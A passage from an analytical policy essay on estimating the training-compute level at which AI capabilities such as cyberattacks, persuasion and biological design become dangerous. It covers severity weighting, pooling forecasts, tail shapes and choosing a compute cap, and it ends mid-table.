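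Listing near-duplicate capabilities separately can also overstate the risk. If an analyst lists the same capability twice and treats the entries as independent, its 9% chance becomes 17%. But some similar capabilities are distinct. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis in which Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, while its lead in finding the underlying flaws was less clear. A reasonable rule is to list two capabilities separately if one could emerge well before the other and do serious harm on its own.

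Autonomy fails the second half of that rule. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) points out that autonomy could be a shared cause of many other harms, or could be harmless. An analyst can account for it by defining each of the other capabilities as something the model does without human help.

The onset of dangerous persuasion is harder to estimate. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) ranked fifteen models on several persuasion tests and compared the rankings with general capability. The correlations ranged from −0.57 to 0.90. The lowest came from a test that requires arguing for a false claim, which the more capable models more often declined to do. An onset estimate assumes that no safeguards restrict the model, so these refusals aren't evidence that capable models are worse at deception. But another manipulation test, MakeMePay, had a correlation of −0.04, and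 nobody can extrapolate an onset from scores that don't rise with capability.

The analyst could express this ignorance with a very wide distribution. If the median were 10^28 and the standard deviation three orders of magnitude, persuasion would have a 25% chance of beginning at or below 10^26. It would then contribute more to the risk than any other capability on the list, even though it is the least understood. A capability should therefore have some evidence of an early and serious onset before it determines the cap.

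### Biological models that need far less compute

Pilz and colleagues argue that the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Their argument applies to general models but not to narrow ones, which learn from specialized data and can be useful at a tiny fraction of the compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When researchers had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it proposed tens of thousands in under six hours.

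Most of the concern is about biological tools, which GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* defines as AI systems developed with biological data, such as genetic sequences, to support biological research and engineering. Some help design new proteins or viruses. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a lower reporting threshold for such models. Developers had to report a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" if its training used more than 10^23 operations, compared with 10^26 for a general model. The order didn't prohibit anything, and President Trump revoked it on entering office.

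Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written while the order was in force, found one model well above the lower reporting level, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model trained in China with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP (2023 algorithms). More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of that level. Even the strictest of the proposed general caps, 10^24 FLOP, would have allowed them all. Training compute for biological models had been growing 8- to 10-fold a year, so the largest might have passed 10^24 FLOP within months if the trend continued.

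Later assessments looked at what the tools can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and selected 57 for closer study. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index of 57 leading tools, with 13 rated "Red" (high concern) and 15 rated "Amber" (needing case-by-case follow-up). Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. RAND is now building an observatory to keep such ratings current.

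A tool can be rated Red without crossing a danger bar by itself. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. Language models help mainly with planning and other stages where the obstacle is a lack of information, while design tools help mainly with enhancing the agent. Neither helps much with physically producing and delivering it.

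General models and biological design tools can also work together. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) considers general agents that plan, use external tools and carry out complex workflows. An agent that can run a design tool for a novice may cross a biological danger bar that neither the agent nor the tool would cross alone. Estimates of the general model's onset should therefore assume that it has access to the best biological tools available on the stated date.

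One cap cannot sensibly cover both general capabilities and specialized tools. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a design tool becomes dangerous at a median of 10^23.5 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave about a 1% risk from the three general capabilities, if they are independent, and a 69% risk from the tool. Reducing the tool's risk to 7% would require a cap of 10^22 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted over 200 models at or above 10^23 FLOP, so a cap that low would prohibit much ordinary AI work to stop a few specialized models.

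A separate, lower cap for biological models avoids that problem but has others. The order's lower threshold covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left a gap, as Epoch AI noticed. A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, and could take in all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences without biology making up most of its data. A treaty could drop the word and apply the lower cap to any model trained on more than a set amount of biological data. But nobody knows what that amount should be, and inspectors would find it difficult to check the data. The cap would also be hard to enforce, because clusters small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft could carry out runs above it.

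Other controls look more promising for these tools. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) discusses identifying the riskiest ones, requiring risk assessments, and giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. These controls come too late for many existing tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A general cap can't recall those tools either, so the minimum used to set the cap should cover only what general models can do.

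### Weighting by severity

A low minimum can also be misleading because the capability that begins first may do little harm. One response is to give each capability a severity, w_i, and calculate the expected severity at each possible cap:

expected severity at c = Σ w_i × F_i(c)

In the next example, all numbers are invented, and each onset has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders.

| Capability | Severity | Median onset (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Chance at or below 10^25 | Chance at or below 10^26 |
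|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated fraud | 1 | 10^26 | 25% | 50% |
| Attack on a power grid | 20 | 10^28 | 2% | 9% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1,000 | 10^29 | 0.4% | 2% |

If the onsets are independent, the chance that at least one has begun by 10^26 FLOP is 56%, mostly because of fraud. But fraud makes up only 2% of the expected severity, and the pandemic 91%. Lowering the cap to 10^25 FLOP cuts that chance by about half, to 27%, and the expected severity by 82%.

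The weighted sum can be computed without knowing how the onsets are correlated, because expected values add whether or not the onsets are independent. But it assumes that the harms also add, and a model that can both break into laboratories' computers and design pathogens might cause more harm than the two capabilities would separately.

The weights are the weak point in this example. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance of success and the harm per success. In their cyber model, common crimes such as phishing account for about 73% of the added harm, or $50 billion of $68 billion a year. They assumed that AI gives defenders no help. They also put no figure on the harm from biological attacks, so the largest weight in the example has the least evidence behind it. If that weight were 100 instead of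 1,000, the expected severity at 10^26 FLOP would fall from 25 to 4.6.

A simpler method is to list only the capabilities that could cause some minimum amount of harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If the harm has to come from a single incident, most fraud would not qualify, and the 56% chance in the example would fall to 11%. Governments are more likely to agree on such a minimum than on whether a pandemic is 100 or 1,000 times as bad as fraud.

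Automated AI research fits neither method well, because it does no direct harm. Its severity depends on what the resulting models could do and how quickly they would appear. Automated research still belongs on the list if the cap is meant to prevent superintelligence.

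## Combining the estimates into one distribution

An analyst may have several distributions for the amount of training compute at which a single dangerous capability emerges, such as one from biological anchors, one from test scores and one from an expert panel. Pooling combines them into one distribution, which a government can use to estimate the risk that would remain under each possible cap.

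### Converting the inputs

Pooling distributions makes sense only if they all describe the same quantity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trend in hacking scores puts the onset for cyberattacks at 10^27.5 FLOP with 2026 algorithms, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Suppose also that the Direct Approach gives an upper bound for transformative AI, with a median of 10^32.5 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and a standard deviation of three orders. The trend alone gives a 7% chance of an onset at or below 10^26 FLOP. Averaging the two distributions lowers that chance to 4%, even though the second is an upper bound for a different capability and assumes older algorithms.

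The bound does not justify this reduction. It is an upper limit on the compute needed to reach a harder target with older methods, so it is compatible with models becoming dangerous hackers at 10^27.5 FLOP, or even at 10^25. The next table converts the bound, one step at a time, to the quantity that the trend describes, though the last two corrections are invented.

| Correction | Median (FLOP) | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) |
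|---|---|---|
| None | 10^32.5 (2023 algorithms) | 3.0 |
| Compute requirement falls to a third each year until 2026 | 10^31.1 (2026 algorithms) | 3.0 |
| Lower bar, cyberattack instead of TAI: minus 3 ± 1.5 orders | 10^28.1 (2026 algorithms) | 3.4 |
| Estimate instead of upper bound: minus 1 ± 1 order | 10^27.1 (2026 algorithms) | 3.5 |

After conversion, the same average gives a 22% chance of an onset at or below 10^26 FLOP, more than five times the first answer. If the analyst can't defend any figure for the last two steps, it would be better to leave the bound out of the pool and use it only to check the upper end.

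Some published distributions also take into account that TAI hasn't been built yet. Epoch AI adjusted its Direct Approach distribution for the absence of TAI after eight years of training runs at about 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one at 10^25. Cotra made a similar adjustment, setting the probability below about 10^23 FLOP to zero and reducing it by smaller amounts up to 10^27. The absence of TAI doesn't rule out a model that is dangerous at hacking, so an analyst who lowers the bar from TAI to dangerous capabilities should undo both adjustments.

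### Two ways to pool

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If source i gives a chance F_i(c) that danger begins at or below compute level c, and has a weight w_i, the pooled chance is:

F(c) = Σ w_i × F_i(c)

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean of densities. A density f_i(x) measures how much probability the source puts near the exponent x. The analyst raises each density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and divides by a constant Z so that the total probability is 1:

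f(x) = (1/Z) × ∏ f_i(x)^(w_i)

In both cases the weights add up to 1. The following invented example uses three sources. Each is a bell curve over the exponent, converted to the same bar and to 2026 algorithms.

| Source | Weight | Median onset (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor model | 0.3 | 10^31 | 3 |
| Trend in test scores | 0.4 | 10^27.5 | 1 |
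| Expert panel | 0.3 | 10^28.5 | 2 |

At 10^25.7 FLOP, the three sources give chances of 3.9%, 3.6% and 8.1%. The linear pool gives 0.3 × 3.9% + 0.4 × 3.6% + 0.3 × 8.1%, or about 5%.

The logarithmic pool of several bell curves is another bell curve. Its median is the average of the sources' medians on a log scale, with each source counted in proportion to its weight divided by its variance. This ratio is 0.3/9 = 0.033 for the anchor model, 0.4/1 = 0.4 for the trend and 0.3/4 = 0.075 for the panel, which puts the median at 10^27.9 FLOP. The ratios add up to 0.508, so the standard deviation is 1/√0.508, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The trend has a weight of only 40% but accounts for 79% of that sum because its curve is the narrowest.

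| Cumulative probability | Linear pool (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Logarithmic pool (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10^22.4 | 10^23.5 |
| 1% | 10^24.35 | 10^24.6 |
| 5% | 10^25.7 | 10^25.6 |
| 50% | 10^28.3 | 10^27.9 |
| 95% | 10^33.9 | 10^30.2 |

The linear and logarithmic pools nearly agree at 5% but differ by about one order of magnitude at 0.1%. The trend estimate puts almost no probability below 10^23 FLOP. The logarithmic pool multiplies the sources' densities, so the trend's near-zero density suppresses the other two sources in that range, and a density of exactly zero would make the pooled density zero too. The linear pool keeps the other sources' tails, scaled down by their weights.

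That makes the linear pool more cautious than the logarithmic pool at very low compute levels, but less cautious at 10^26 FLOP, where it gives a chance of 7.3% against the logarithmic pool's 9.0%. Nearly two thirds of the last 0.1% of probability in the linear pool's far tail comes from the anchor model, even though that model has the highest median of the three, because its distribution is so wide.

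### Rival models and people's opinions

Cotra's weighted mixture of hypotheses is a linear pool. At most one hypothesis can be right, so the chance of a low onset is the sum of its chances under each hypothesis, weighted by the probability that the hypothesis is right. A logarithmic pool would have put most of the probability in the middle, between the lifetime and evolution anchors, even if the truth were at one end.

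*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) applied the same reasoning to five models that forecast when transformative or general AI will arrive. It took a linear average of the forecasts, weighting each model by the probability Epoch AI staff gave to its assumptions being essentially right. Cotra's model got half the weight. A model by Tom Davidson, which starts from how long AI researchers had tried without success, got 28%. The pooled median was 2089, and the 90% quantile was 3022.

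Wynroe and colleagues treated five forecasts based on judgment differently, including those of the prediction platform Metaculus and of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record. They combined the information in these forecasts with a weighted geometric mean of the odds, because a forecaster who has already considered all the evidence isn't offering a hypothesis that is either right or wrong. (For a yes-or-no question, this method is the same as a logarithmic pool.) The median was 2045 and the 90% quantile 2107. The two results came from different inputs, so the method doesn't explain the whole gap between them. But Wynroe and colleagues warn that their combined timelines are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of pooling. They also note that the forecasts do not all define transformative AI in the same way, so the conversion problem applies here too.

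*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) sets out what each method assumes. Only linear pools make the pooled probability of an event depend solely on the sources' probabilities for that event while also preserving any distribution that all the sources share. With a linear pool, officials setting a cap can calculate the pooled risk at 10^26 FLOP from the sources' risks at that level alone, and nobody can change the result by adding other compute levels to the question.

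Dietrich and List nevertheless think that linear pooling is justified only as a fair procedure, not as a way of getting closer to the truth. Among other things, they want new evidence to have the same effect whether the group pools before or after taking it into account. Logarithmic pools have this property, unlike linear pools with fixed weights.

For rival models, the analyst can fix this by updating the weights as well. Cotra did so informally. Removing the low compute levels cut about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and 10% from short horizons, and she treated the loss as a reason to trust the lifetime anchor less. In the invented example, suppose a model trained on 10^27 FLOP crosses the bar. Before that result, the chance of an onset at or below that level was 9% under the anchor model, 31% under the trend and 23% under the panel. Multiplying each source's weight by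 its chance, then rescaling the weights to sum to 100%, changes them from 30%, 40% and 30% to 13%, 56% and 31%.

Statisticians have a different complaint about the linear pool. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that a weighted average of well-calibrated forecasts is itself badly calibrated, and *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) shows that the pooled distribution is too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan think the extra width helps explain why the method works well in practice, since the individual forecasts are often too narrow. The forecasts of AI spending in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were too narrow, and so was the trend that AISI fitted to hacking ability, so the extra width probably helps here.

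A forecaster with enough past cases can correct the width instead of hoping that the two errors cancel. Weather forecasters, for example, have rescaled each distribution around its own median before averaging, usually making it narrower. Nobody has enough past cases of AI becoming dangerous at a known level of training compute to estimate how much to rescale these distributions.

Evidence for the geometric methods comes mostly from yes-or-no questions. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post, describes a study in which a geometric mean of odds, after being pushed further from even odds, did better than the mean, the median and several more complicated pools. That adjustment could be dangerous for a cap. If the pooled chance of an onset below some level is 5%, doubling the logarithm of the odds, which is within the range the study fitted, cuts the chance to 0.3%. The adjustment is reasonable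 when forecasters hold separate evidence that points the same way, but estimates of danger-onset compute share much of their evidence, so the linear pool seems the better default.

### Choosing the weights

An analyst can base the weights on track record or judgment, or make them all equal. Gneiting and Ranjan prefer the weights that would have given past outcomes the highest probability, and they tested this on daily temperatures and stock returns, where outcomes are plentiful. The danger crossings so far can shift the weights, as in the 10^27 FLOP example, but there are too few to determine them.

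People have to choose the weights by judgment, and their judgments vary widely. The eight Epoch AI staff members who gave weights for the 2023 review assigned Cotra's model anywhere from 0.14 to 0.83. The next table gives the invented anchor model each of those weights and divides the rest between the trend and the panel in the same proportion as before.

| Weight on the anchor model | Linear pool: chance at or below 10^26 FLOP (2026 algorithms) | Linear pool: chance at or below 10^27 FLOP (2026 algorithms) | Logarithmic pool: standard deviation (orders of magnitude) |
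|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 8% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 0.83 | 5% | 12% | 2.2 |

The linear result always stays within the range of its sources, so the choice of weights hardly matters at 10^26 FLOP, where the sources give between 5% and 11%. It matters a good deal at 10^27 FLOP, where they give between 9% and 31%. In the logarithmic pool, the weights also change how spread out the combined distribution is. De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2015) warn in *Combining probability distributions* that logarithmic pools depend heavily on the weights.

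Equal weights avoid these arguments, but they let whoever draws up the list of sources influence the result. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model and GATE have requirements close to Cotra's, and Davidson's drew on her report. Suppose an analyst enters all three as separate sources beside the trend and the panel, and each has the distribution of the invented anchor model. The anchor distribution then gets 60% of the weight instead of a third, and the chance of an onset at or below 10^27 FLOP falls from 21% to 16%, although the analyst has learned almost nothing new. It would be better to give the three models one source's weight and divide it among them.

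### When three estimates are worth fewer than three

Estimates can share inputs even when they come from different methods. The anchor model, the trend and the panel may all use the same rate of algorithmic progress to adjust to 2026 methods, and the panelists have probably seen the other two estimates. The 2023 review has the same problem. Among its five judgment-based forecasts, Cotra's uses her own model with new inputs, and Karnofsky's draws on several of the models in the review's model-based group. Wynroe and colleagues kept the two groups separate, which at least avoids counting a model twice, once directly and once through a forecaster who used it.

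If n estimates are equally precise and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, together they carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Three estimates are worth 1.5 independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and about 1.2 if it is 0.8.

Ignoring this causes the largest error when the analyst multiplies densities without weights. Dietrich and List recommend one such method, multiplicative pooling, for people whose opinions are based on private information. In the three-source example, unweighted multiplication shrinks the standard deviation to 0.86 orders of magnitude. A cap of 10^25.3 FLOP then appears to leave a risk of 0.1%, compared with 3% under the linear pool.

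*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* reviews an approach that can account for the overlap between sources. The decision maker starts with their own distribution, treats the sources' distributions as data and updates with Bayes' rule. To do this, they have to state how strongly the sources' errors are related. That figure would be a guess, but readers could see it and try another.

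### The case against pooling

Some disagreements between models shouldn't be averaged away. Suppose one model puts the onset at 10^26 FLOP and another at 10^34, both with 2026 algorithms and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is a bell curve around 10^30 FLOP, also with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so it concentrates its probability in a range that both models treat as almost impossible. The linear pool keeps two separate humps, but its median is also 10^30, and a government that sees only the median won't know that it comes from two incompatible theories.

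The alternative is to publish the set of distributions and show the risk under each, as in the following table for the three-source example.

| Cap (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Anchor model | Trend | Expert panel | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.0% | 0.02% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 10^25 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 10^26 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 11% | 7.3% |
| 10^27 | 9% | 31% | 23% | 22% |

The source that gives the highest risk changes with the cap, which the pooled column doesn't show. Under the two lower caps, most of the estimated risk comes from the panel and the anchor model, so someone who doubts the trend has little to object to. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the trend contributes the most, so checking it would be the obvious next step.

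If officials keep a set of estimates and look at the highest risk in each row, one careless source can determine the cap. Deciding which sources belong in the set also amounts to giving each a weight of one or zero. Officials who refuse to state weights still imply some weighting when they choose a single cap, but nobody can examine it.

Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise from a consensus. In a compromise, the members of a group keep their own opinions and adopt the pooled one only when they act together. For a cap, this would mean calculating the risk from a linear pool with published weights and printing each source's distribution beside the pooled one.

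## The shape of the distribution and its lower tail

Analysts who fit a curve to a few estimates often choose a bell curve for convenience. The choice has little effect near the middle of the distribution, but it largely determines the estimated risk at the low compute levels where a cautious government would set a cap.

### Three curves that agree at 5%

Suppose three analysts agree on a median onset of 10^28 FLOP with 2026 algorithms and a 5% quantile of 10^24.7 FLOP (these numbers are invented). The first analyst uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, the second uses a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks similar but has heavier tails, and the third uses a uniform distribution.

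| Shape | 1% quantile (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Chance at or below 10^23 | Chance at or below 10^24 | Chance at or below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10^23.3 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 16% |
| Student t | 10^21.6 | 1.9% | 3.2% | 12% |
| Uniform | 10^24.4 | 0% | 0% | 23% |

All three curves give the same cap if officials accept a 5% risk, but if they accept only 1%, the caps differ by 2.8 orders of magnitude. That is almost as much as the caps in the published proposals differ from one another.

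A normal distribution makes sense if the error in the exponent is the sum of many small, independent errors. Estimates of how much training compute makes AI dangerous don't fit this description well, because a single wrong input, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, can shift the result by several orders of magnitude.

A Student t distribution makes sense if the analyst also doesn't know how wide the bell curve should be. Three degrees of freedom correspond to estimating the width from four past errors, and the record of forecasts for dangerous capabilities is about that short. But the lower tail of this curve is absurd, because it puts a 0.1% chance on an onset at or below 10^13.7 FLOP, which an A100 chip performs in less than a fifth of a second.

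A uniform distribution assigns equal probability to every order of magnitude between two limits and zero probability to everything outside them. Cotra used it for horizon length, where she had little reason to favor one value over another. In the example, the lower limit is 10^24.3 FLOP, and the claim that danger cannot begin below that would be hard to defend.

At 10^26 FLOP the order of the three curves reverses, and the heavy-tailed Student t gives the lowest risk. All three have the same 5% quantile and median, so each puts 45% of its probability between those points, but the Student t puts more of that 45% close to the median. Heavy tails are therefore a cautious choice only for caps below the 5% quantile.

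### Lopsided curves

The three curves are symmetrical, but the errors in an estimate may not be. Cotra gave her evolution anchor a longer tail on the low side. She reasoned that researchers could probably match evolution with as much computation as it used, and might well need much less. She gave the lifetime anchor a longer tail on the high side, because she thought training a model might take far more computation than a person's brain performs as the person grows up.

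The skew of the lifetime anchor's distribution matters more for a cap than the long lower tail of the evolution anchor's. The evolution anchor's median is 15 orders of magnitude above 10^26 FLOP, so even a long lower tail adds little probability there. The lifetime anchor's median is close to the proposed caps, and the skew makes its lower tail thinner than that of a symmetrical curve.

Danger-onset compute seems likely to have a longer tail on the low side, because one unusually efficient developer can lower it, while an inefficient one can't raise it. Several of the estimates behind the distribution are also upper bounds. An analyst can represent the longer tail by joining two half bell curves of different widths at the median. If the lower half in the example has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude and the upper half one and a half, the chance of an onset at or below 10^24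 FLOP is 9%, compared with 2.3% for the symmetrical bell curve with a standard deviation of two.

### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) derived a different shape from a simple model of repeated attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In one version of the model, each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run counts as an attempt, and every attempt has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

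The analyst chooses a probability p₁ that the first trial succeeds and a number v of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the analyst holds that first guess. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is:

v / (v/p₁ + n)

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial probability of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the probability of success on the next trial falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten. Davidson mostly used one virtual success.

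The analyst also has to decide when to start counting failures. Davidson tried two anchors. In the first, he assumed that AGI needs at least as much compute as a human brain uses in two weeks, about 10^21 FLOP, and that there is a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41 FLOP, the total compute used by evolution. In the second, he started with the compute that one dollar bought in 1956, roughly 10^6 FLOP, and put the 50% point at 10^24 FLOP, the total a human brain uses during childhood.

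An order of magnitude contains about 231 trials, so we can turn the first version into a distribution over compute. With one virtual success, the chance of an onset at or below 10^x FLOP is (x − 21)/(x − 1), which is 13% at 10^24 and 20% at 10^26. The probability per order of magnitude is highest at the starting point of 10^21 FLOP and declines slowly above it. The lower tail therefore depends heavily on the starting point, below which the probability is zero.

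Counting the failures so far makes the two versions surprisingly similar. If runs up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP have not produced AGI, the chance that the next order of magnitude will is 3.7% with the first anchor and 2.5% with the second, although their 50% points are 17 orders apart. (These figures ignore changes in algorithms.)

Davidson acknowledges that the basic model makes early success too likely, so he tried a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. With two achievements and the 50% point still at 10^41 FLOP, the chance that AGI takes 10^24 FLOP or less drops from 13% to 7%. The same reasoning applies if an AI needs several separate skills to be dangerous.

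The model is most useful when an analyst knows little besides the record of failure. According to Epoch AI, its weaknesses include ignoring evidence about how close current systems are to the goal and responding little to small changes in the definition of AGI. An analyst who wants a curve for cyberattacks instead of AGI would need new inputs and would have little basis in the model for choosing them.

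### Updating on the absence of a catastrophe

The largest training runs of 2026, at 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, have not led to a catastrophe. If the danger bar is the ability to cause one, this is evidence that the onset is higher. The same inference doesn't apply to lower bars, some of which developers say their models have crossed. The simplest update is a hard cut, which removes all the probability below the largest run and scales up the rest.

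Barnett and Besiroglu object that a hard cut makes the probability jump from zero to a substantial value at an arbitrary point. Most people who learn that 10^25 FLOP was not enough would also lower the probability of slightly higher values. But Barnett and Besiroglu say they know of no principled way to do this.

Cotra cut the lower tail gradually. She kept none of the probability at 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used for AlphaStar, and all of it at 10^27. The share rises steadily in between, so half remains at 10^25. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, so companies could have afforded much larger runs.

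Epoch's method also takes into account how long the runs have gone on without producing the feared result. It treats the arrival of transformative AI as a Poisson process, in which an event can happen at any moment at a given average rate. If the requirement is T and the largest runs use C, the rate is (C/T)^0.3 per year. The probability that nothing happens in t years is then:

exp(−t × (C/T)^0.3)

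The analyst multiplies the probability of each possible requirement T by this multiplier and rescales the results to add up to 100%. After one uneventful year, the multiplier is 37% for a requirement equal to the largest runs, 14% for one ten times lower and 61% for one ten times higher. Epoch AI chose the exponent of 0.3 to make the update smooth. With an exponent of 1, the multiplier would be almost zero for a requirement ten times lower and 90% for one ten times higher, which is much closer to a hard cut.

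The table applies the three methods to the pooled distribution from the invented three-source example. Cotra's limits are the ones she chose in 2020, and the Epoch row assumes one year of runs at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. (Epoch then turns the updated process back into a distribution, a step left out here.)

| Update | Probability removed | 5% quantile (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Chance at or below 10^26 | Chance at or below 10^27 |
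|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10^25.7 | 7.3% | 22% |
| Hard cut at 5 × 10^26 | 16% | 10^26.9 | 0% | 7% |
| Cotra's graded cut | 5% | 10^26.1 | 4.2% | 18% |
| Epoch's method | 33% | 10^26.7 | 1.1% | 9% |

Cotra's update is the mildest because she designed it for the much smaller runs of 2020. An analyst can't just move it up to start at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because it would then remove 54% of the probability and count the absence of a catastrophe as evidence against requirements as high as 5 × 10^30 FLOP. A run of that size would cost about $3.5 trillion at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, so the fact that nobody has tried one is not evidence about whether it would be dangerous.

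### Why the cleared range may not be safe

There are several reasons to doubt that the hard cut is literally right. It implies that any cap below 5 × 10^26 FLOP is perfectly safe, and that lowering the cap to 10^24 FLOP would give up useful AI without reducing risk.

A model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed. MIRI points out that evaluators often fail to draw out everything a model can do, that test results may not carry over to the real world, and that testers rarely examine how a model interacts with the wider world. Suppose a catastrophe would have happened by now in only half of the cases where the onset is at or below 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The analyst should then remove only half of the probability in that range. This puts the 5% quantile at 10^26.2 FLOP instead of 10^26.9, and the chance that the onset is at or below 10^26 FLOP at 4% instead of zero.

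An existing model can also become dangerous later, when users find better prompts and tools or spend more on inference. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore evidence only about how people have used the model so far.

Harm also takes time, because an attacker has to get access to the model, plan an attack and carry it out. Epoch's method can allow for this because its multiplier depends on time. For a requirement equal to the compute used in the largest runs, one uneventful month gives a multiplier of 92%, so a newly released model provides very little evidence of safety. The method still assumes the rate is constant from the first day, which probably overstates the evidence from the early months.

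New algorithms can make training runs dangerous at compute levels that had been ruled out. A floor of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 2026 algorithms drops to about 6 × 10^25 after two years if the compute requirement falls threefold a year, and to 5 × 10^24 if it falls tenfold a year. Cotra likewise expected distributions for later years to put more probability on low compute levels, possibly below 10^23. An analyst should therefore cut off the distribution at the floor first, then shift all of it, including the floor, to account for algorithmic progress by the date the cap is meant for.

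MIRI hopes that the dangerous level of training compute is higher than what the best existing models used, but it doesn't know by how much, so it set its cap well below what those models used. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. The comparison is reasonable for a cap that has to last for years, but the absence of a catastrophe so far is some evidence that the levels of compute already reached are not dangerous.

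### Could far less compute be enough?

The best argument for a heavy lower tail is that the human brain learns efficiently. If a brain runs at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the range Carlsmith considered, it performs between 10^22 and 10^26 operations in its first 32 years. Some people become expert hackers or biologists in that time. Evolution may have given the brain a head start, but the genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so it can't contain much detailed knowledge.

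Cotra described two ways a developer might train a transformative model with about that much compute. The model could be thousands of times smaller than the brain and learn from very quick feedback, or it could be large but need far less data than existing trends suggest. She thought both unlikely within a few years of 2020.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects a learning algorithm closer to the brain's to need far less compute than today's language models. Yudkowsky also expects new methods to lower the requirement. These are reasons to think the estimate might be too high, but they don't show by how much. *Biological Anchors* notes that Yudkowsky offers few numbers, apart from a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

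Cotra's main argument against putting much probability on the lower tail is economic. If a little more compute could produce transformative AI, investors were badly mispricing AI companies and everything those companies buy. Economic growth would also have to jump about tenfold without passing through the rates in between, and technologies rarely cause such jumps.

The history of the field since then is also evidence against a sudden leap. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's report with correctly predicting that larger training runs would drive progress, and finds that its assumptions mostly held up better than those of its critics. But it considers her forecast of the 2050s no longer plausible and places current views mostly between the late 2020s and the 2040s. So a forecaster can be right about scaling and still overestimate how long progress will take.

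The economic argument shows that companies today probably don't know of a method that needs much less compute, but it doesn't rule out a later discovery, because investors can't price an algorithm that doesn't exist yet. The two sides are therefore partly talking about different quantities. Danger-onset compute with 2026 algorithms excludes undiscovered methods by definition. The correction for future progress should account for them by giving a large drop in the onset a higher probability than a bell curve would.

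Stating this possibility openly seems better than hiding it in the choice of a Student t distribution. For example, an analyst could start with a bell curve with a median of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, then add an invented 2% chance that, while the cap is in force, somebody discovers a method that lowers the median onset to 10^24 FLOP, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The chance of an onset at or below 10^24 FLOP rises from 2.3% to 3.2%, the same as under the Student t in the first table, but critics can now see the 2% and dispute it. Even a cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent danger in only half the cases where somebody finds such a method.

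## From the distribution to the height of a cap

A distribution for danger-onset compute shows how much risk each possible cap would leave, but officials still have to choose a cap. They can decide in advance how much risk to tolerate, or they can compare the risk that each further order of magnitude of compute adds with the benefit of allowing it. More uncertainty nearly always lowers the cap if they fix a tolerated risk, but it can raise the cap if they weigh risk against benefit.

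### Fixing a tolerated risk

The quantile rule puts the cap at the compute level where the chance that danger has begun equals the tolerated risk. For a bell curve over the exponent:

log₁₀(cap) = log₁₀(median) − z × standard deviation

Here z is 1.64 for a tolerated risk of 5% and 2.33 for 1%. The table uses an invented median of 10^28 FLOP with 2026 algorithms.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Cap at 5% risk (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Cap at 1% risk (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) |
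|---|---|---|
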